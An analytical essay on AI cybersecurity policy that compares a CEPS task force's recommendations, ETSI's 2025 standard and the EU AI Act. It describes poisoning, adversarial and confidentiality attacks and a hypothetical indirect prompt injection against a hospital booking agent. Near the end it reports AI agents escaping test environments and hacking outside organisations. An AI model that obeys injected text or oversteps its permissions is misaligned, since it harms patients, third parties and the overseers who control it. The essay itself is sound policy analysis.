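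Recommendation 17 is to prepare an incident plan and a map of how systems depend on each other. For example, the hospital's classifier and a program that measures tumours might both have learned from the same X-ray collection. If that collection turns out to be poisoned, staff can see from the map that they should suspend both, even if only one has made visible errors. This is among the cheapest of the six recommendations, and no member recorded an objection to it.

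### A defence that had already failed

The list of measures in recommendation 15 ends with techniques for making AI more reliable, including defensive distillation. Papernot and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). Developers train a network and then use its probabilities as labels for further training. A picture's label might be "90% seven, 10% one" instead of "seven". The resulting network reacts much less to small changes in its input. On one test network, the average share of an input that an attacker had to alter rose from 1.55% to 14.08%.

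Carlini and Wagner soon broke defensive distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), they slightly modified a standard attack and fooled a protected network on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits. A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they presented three new attacks that always succeeded, with or without distillation. Distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but only because it hid the network's weak points from those attacks without removing them.

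The task force recommended distillation five years later, and the rapporteurs repeated the advice in their April 2021 CEPS commentary. No footnote records dissent on this point. A company that followed the advice might have gained little security but felt safer, and might have neglected other protections as a result.

Randomisation, another technique on the list, fits poorly with the stated aim of making AI more reproducible. A system that adds random changes to its inputs may label the same scan differently on different days. An auditor could then reproduce a failure only if the log also contained the random values.

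### Current guidance, language models and agents

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), is a newer benchmark. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies and on a British government code of practice. It contains 13 principles and distinguishes what organisations "shall" do from what they "should" do. Because standards are voluntary, the "shall" provisions bind only organisations that want to comply with this one.

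| Task force, 2021 | ETSI, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suitability test | Shall document the need, the security risks and the planned protections when deciding whether to build |
| Attack detection | Shall keep logs; should analyse them for anomalies |
| Test records | Shall test before release; should share findings with the operator |
| Auditability | Shall keep an audit trail covering models, datasets and prompts |
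| Incident plan and map | Shall test incident and recovery plans; shall list assets and their connections |

Much of the task force's procedural advice is therefore still sound. Detection remains the weakest part, as the dissenting members expected. ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls an organisation applies. Its guidance is more practical than the task force's in two ways. ETSI specifies who is responsible for each duty, whereas the task force assigns the suitability test to "all stakeholders". ETSI also accepts that many organisations will use other people's models and asks them to investigate the supplier, whereas the task force recommends in-house development. But ETSI's assessment does not explicitly cover alternatives to AI, one of the best questions Comiter raised.

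The larger difference is that the task force wrote mainly with classifiers in mind, which receive an input and return a label. A language model also takes instructions from text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document that the model reads, an attack called indirect prompt injection. An operator can also change a model's behaviour by editing its standing instructions, called the system prompt, without changing its weights or training data. A log of code, data and parameters might not show that edit, so ETSI recommends recording changes to system prompts too.

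Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with other software, add the risk of harmful actions. ETSI requires developers and operators to grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and to assess the risks of each permission. The task force's 17 recommendations contain no equivalent. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, note that machine learning research concentrates on models, while the law applies to whole systems. This difference is especially important for agents, because the same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. Comparing a system with its clone is also less useful for agents, since a language model may word its answer differently each time and an alarm that reacts to any difference would go off constantly.

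Suppose the hospital later buys an agent that reads referral letters and books scans. An instruction hidden in a letter could make it move one patient to the front of the queue. If the agent can only draft bookings for staff to confirm, the staff have a chance to notice the change. If it can also edit medical records, the same instruction could do much greater harm. The five questions of the suitability test still apply, but the hospital would have to ask them about each permission separately.

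## The task force's input on the EU AI Act and what the law adopted

The task force's recommendations were voluntary, but the AI Act set binding rules on part of the same subject. It bans a few practices and sets requirements for high-risk systems. These include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assists in robotic surgery, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Pupillo and the task force commented on EU AI policy in January 2020, before there was a draft law, and again in May 2021, just after the Commission proposed one.

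### The evaluation of January 2020

The EU began with voluntary guidelines. In April 2019 its High-Level Expert Group on AI, with more than 50 members from companies, universities, public bodies and civil society, published ethics guidelines with a pilot assessment list of questions for people who develop or use AI. Pupillo, Ferreira and Fantin (2020) went through the list's 131 items in *CEPS Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* and added the task force's analysis and suggestions.

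The task force judged each item on six criteria: whether it refers to existing law, such as the GDPR or the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights; whether it rests on moral principles alone; whether it recognises that attacks on AI differ fundamentally from traditional cyberattacks; whether it suits different levels of risk; whether developers and small firms can easily measure and implement it; and whether it is likely to create obstacles for industry. The criteria reflect the group's mixed membership, and they can conflict. For instance, a demand for regular attack tests would recognise how attacks on AI differ but would likely create obstacles for industry.

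The pilot list was weak on the third criterion. Its security questions, reprinted in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, mentioned "data pollution" but otherwise covered vulnerabilities and cyberattacks in general terms. The final list of July 2020 names data poisoning, model evasion (another term for an input attack) and model inversion, in which an attacker infers hidden information from a model's answers. It also has questions about cybersecurity certification and test attacks. On the legal side, it calls for organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights first, with specific questions about data protection. Inside Global Tech's *EU high level working group publishes self assessment for trustworthy AI* (2020) also quotes a question on whether independent third parties can audit the system.

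These changes go in the direction the task force wanted, but over 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, and others could have asked for the same changes. According to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, the pilot phase closed on 1 December 2019, seven weeks before the task force's evaluation appeared. But the experts were still revising the list, and the task force presented its evaluation to Commission officials on the day it was published. Homo Digitalis, which had contributed proposals on human rights, reported "extremely positive feedback" from Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI. Andrea Renda, another CEPS researcher, was a member of the expert group. The task force's comments therefore probably reached the people revising the list, but there is no evidence that they changed any particular question.

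### The response to the Commission's proposal

The 2021 report came out five weeks after the Commission's proposal of 21 April. It supports the proposal's approach and calls the cybersecurity requirements a fundamental step. Its one criticism of the security text is that the proposal "could state more clearly some additional and necessary steps" to secure AI systems. The rapporteurs do not say which article to change or suggest new wording. They offer the task force's recommendations as further guidance, which may help companies but is of limited use to legislators amending the text.

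The rapporteurs also garble the most important sentence. The draft listed tampering with training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake as two separate attacks. The CEPS report merges them into attacks on "training dataset inputs" designed to cause a mistake. The rapporteurs explain the difference correctly elsewhere and had little time, so this looks like hasty copying.

The report says that the task force "supports this approach", but the group's work had ended in March, before the proposal existed. Members could have discussed the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which already favoured rules limited to high-risk uses. It is safer to read the verdict on the draft as the four rapporteurs' own rather than the task force's.

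Their comments on enforcement are more useful. The GDPR had greatly increased the workload of national data protection authorities, but many did not receive enough staff or money to handle it. The rapporteurs warned that an AI law would fail in the same way without funding, expertise and coordination. Citizens would lose trust in the authorities, and companies that expected no inspection might comply less. Since no regulator can monitor the security of every firm's AI systems, the rapporteurs also wanted third-party audits and better internal governance in organisations whose systems affect many people.

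The draft already required member states to give their authorities adequate resources and staff who understood AI. The adopted Article 70 also requires these staff to have expertise in cybersecurity and data protection. However, a duty to provide adequate resources does not guarantee funding. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists setting up national governance among the problems that the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act were meant to address, so the warning was justified.

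### Pupillo's studies for the Commission

Pupillo's most direct work for EU legislators was on general cybersecurity law. CEPS lists three Commission studies on which he was task leader:

| Period | Subject |
|---|---|
| April–November 2020 | Revision of the NIS Directive |
| October 2020–May 2021 | The need for cybersecurity requirements for digital products |
| February–December 2022 | Preparation of the Cyber Resilience Act |

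Pupillo's CV lists no study or submission on the AI Act. Other CEPS researchers contributed to the law through a study, led by Renda, that the Commission used to estimate the costs of its proposal.

The first of Pupillo's studies shows how little such access can guarantee. In its 2021 report, the task force regrets that lawmakers had not used the revision of the NIS Directive to map where essential services, such as energy and transport, rely on AI. Such a map would show, for example, whether one faulty security product could disable several services at once. Either Pupillo had not yet thought of the idea when he worked on that study, or he could not get it into the proposal.

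The other two studies led towards the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which makes manufacturers responsible for the security of software and connected devices, including updates. This fits Pupillo's argument about free riding, since manufacturers must now pay for protection that mostly benefits their customers. The Commission's 2022 proposal for that law already linked it to the AI Act. Pupillo's study is therefore his closest documented connection to the AI Act's security rules, although his CV does not show whether the study dealt with AI.

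### How Article 15 changed

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its paragraph on attacks grew between the draft and the final law:

| | Draft, April 2021 | Adopted text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker might alter | Use or performance | Use, outputs or performance |
| What protective measures must do | Prevent and control attacks | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks |
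| Weaknesses named | Data poisoning, adversarial examples, model flaws | The same, plus model poisoning and confidentiality attacks |

Model poisoning means tampering with a ready-made component that a developer builds on. The supplier of the invented hospital's X-ray classifier might download a general image network and train it further on X-rays. If someone had hidden a flaw in that network, the classifier could inherit it even if every X-ray in the training data was genuine. The task force's protected records of origin cover software libraries and datasets, but it does not mention ready-made models, so the law is more complete on this point.

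In a confidentiality attack, the attacker wants information and may leave the system working perfectly. An attacker might send many scans to the classifier and study how confident its answers are to work out whether a particular patient's X-ray was in the training data. If the training data contained only cancer patients, a match would reveal the patient's diagnosis.

The addition of detection and response matches the task force's recommendation that companies detect attacks and prepare a fallback plan. The law requires such measures only "where appropriate", which allows for some members' doubts that the technology was ready. But the match is weak evidence of influence, because the new wording came from the European Parliament's amendments of June 2023, two years after the report, and "detect" and "respond" are standard terms in cybersecurity.

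### Recommendations with a counterpart in the law

For the other recommendations, the best test is whether the provision was already in the Commission's draft.

| Task force recommendation | Adopted AI Act | In the April 2021 draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Records of design, data and tests | Article 11: technical documentation, including where data came from and signed test reports | Yes |
| Logs | Article 12: automatic recording of events | Yes |
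| Human control | Article 14: oversight by people who can stop the system | Yes, but without the requirement that it halt in a safe state |
| Monitoring after deployment | Article 72: post-market monitoring | Yes |
| Certification | Article 42: an EU cybersecurity certificate can count as proof of compliance | Yes |

The report was published five weeks after the provisions came out, so it cannot have caused them. The task force's earlier discussions could have contributed, since Commission officials attended meetings and reviewed drafts. But the White Paper had already listed record-keeping, robustness and human oversight as possible requirements in February 2020, five months after the task force began. The Commission's plans may well have influenced the task force's recommendations instead.

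The law also settles two points that the task force left open. Members had disagreed about whether developers should keep records of their tests. The Act requires developers to keep logs, signed reports and a description of the test data for ten years, but the technical documentation need not include the data itself. Auditors can therefore check the records without a hospital's supplier having to store patients' scans for a decade. The Act also requires that a system halt in a safe state. At least on paper, this addresses the problem of kill switches, because cutting the power to a moving car would not meet the requirement.

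Several recommendations, most clearly the suitability test, have no counterpart in the Act. A provider must manage the risks of a high-risk system, but nobody has to show that the system is worth those risks or that a simpler program would not do. This omission can be defended, since product safety law does not usually require manufacturers to prove that customers need their products. The GDPR fills part of the gap by requiring, for example, a hospital that processes patients' scans on a large scale to assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. That requirement does not cover a system that controls a power grid and handles no personal data.

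The law also kept the word "trustworthy" instead of "reliable", which matters little given its oversight rules. Its weaker requirements for third-party audits matter more, because providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products may assess their own compliance, and a national authority may look at a system only after something has gone wrong.

The Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which goes beyond both the draft and the task force's input. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must test them with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect both the model and the computers on which it runs. Theft is a serious threat because someone who copies a model's weights can run it elsewhere, remove its safeguards and study it for weaknesses, and the provider can't recall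 the copy.

### Compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act

A high-risk AI system can also be a software product under the Cyber Resilience Act, and assessing its security twice would be wasteful. Recital 77, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, describes how one assessment can cover both laws, and the Cyber Resilience Act contains the binding rule. For example, a company might sell a program for sorting job applications, which customers install on their own computers. The company assesses the program's security risks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. It must also meet the Cyber Resilience Act's general security requirements and record in its declaration of conformity that the program achieves the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. The program then counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, as far as the declaration covers it. The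 company must still show separately that the program is accurate and robust.

The hospital's classifier could not use this route. It would normally count as a medical device, and the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices because they have their own safety rules.

The arrangement saves work, but much depends on the first step, the company's risk assessment. The general requirements cover measures such as access control, encryption and updates, which protect a program's code but do little against an altered input. If the assessment gives little attention to attacks on the model, a file showing sound conventional security could be accepted as evidence of AI security. In 2020, Pupillo, Ferreira and Fantin checked the pilot list for this confusion between AI attacks and traditional cyberattacks.

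### Vague requirements and late standards

Nolte, Rateike and Finck criticise the provisions for leaving central terms unclear. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life cycle, but does not define "appropriate" or specify how to measure it. They read robustness as protection against accidental disturbances and cybersecurity as protection against deliberate ones, a distinction the Act does not draw clearly. They also note that Article 55 requires cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk but, unlike Article 15, does not expressly require robustness.

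Suppose one classifier gives a wrong answer on 2% of slightly altered scans and another on 20%. The Act does not specify whether either error rate is acceptable or how large an alteration the test should use, although both classifiers would fail on nearly every scan if the alteration were strong enough. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but that provision does not mention cybersecurity.

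Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The Commission requests them from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, and a provider that follows a published standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The argument for this system is that technical committees know the field better than legislators and can update a standard faster than the EU can amend an act. The objection is that choosing between, say, 2% and 20% is partly political. Companies can afford to send more experts to the committees than patients' groups can, and they also outnumbered civil society in the CEPS task force.

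The standards were also late. ENISA's *A multilayer framework for good cybersecurity practices for AI* (2023) warned that they would probably not be ready when the law entered into force. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. The Act allows the Commission to write common specifications itself if standards fail to arrive, but the EU postponed the rules instead.

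### The position in December 2026

The European Union made the postponement through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date for many of the high-risk rules. It also simplifies documentation for smaller companies, in line with the task force's concern that record-keeping could favour large ones.

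| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as sorting job applications (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 15 therefore binds no high-risk system yet, more than five years after the proposal. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained time. She objects mainly that the high-risk rules are too demanding, but her point about delay also holds for someone who wants stricter security. The omnibus gives the committees longer to define "appropriate" but doesn't guarantee that they will. The argument for waiting is that companies would otherwise have had to pay for compliance work before anyone could tell them what compliance required.

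By October 2026 only one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, and the cybersecurity standard was still in development. The draft's scope, given in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, repeats the adopted Article 15 almost word for word, including model poisoning and confidentiality attacks. Providers gain no presumption of compliance from following the standard until the EU publishes the reference of the finished version in its Official Journal.

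The Act gives ENISA a smaller role than the task force wanted. ENISA has a permanent seat on the Act's advisory forum and prepares the EU's cybersecurity certification schemes, which providers can use under Article 42. But it does not supervise AI systems. National authorities will do most of that, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for those models since 2 August 2026. Its first test concerns accidents during safety testing. In the summer an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information.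 The Commission's requests to leading providers cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or delay them until January, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

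Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission's best argument is in Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. On that reading, a company could breach the Act by failing to foresee that an agent might escape during a test. If the exemption prevails, the duty would begin only when the company releases the model, too late to protect the organisations the agents had already hacked.
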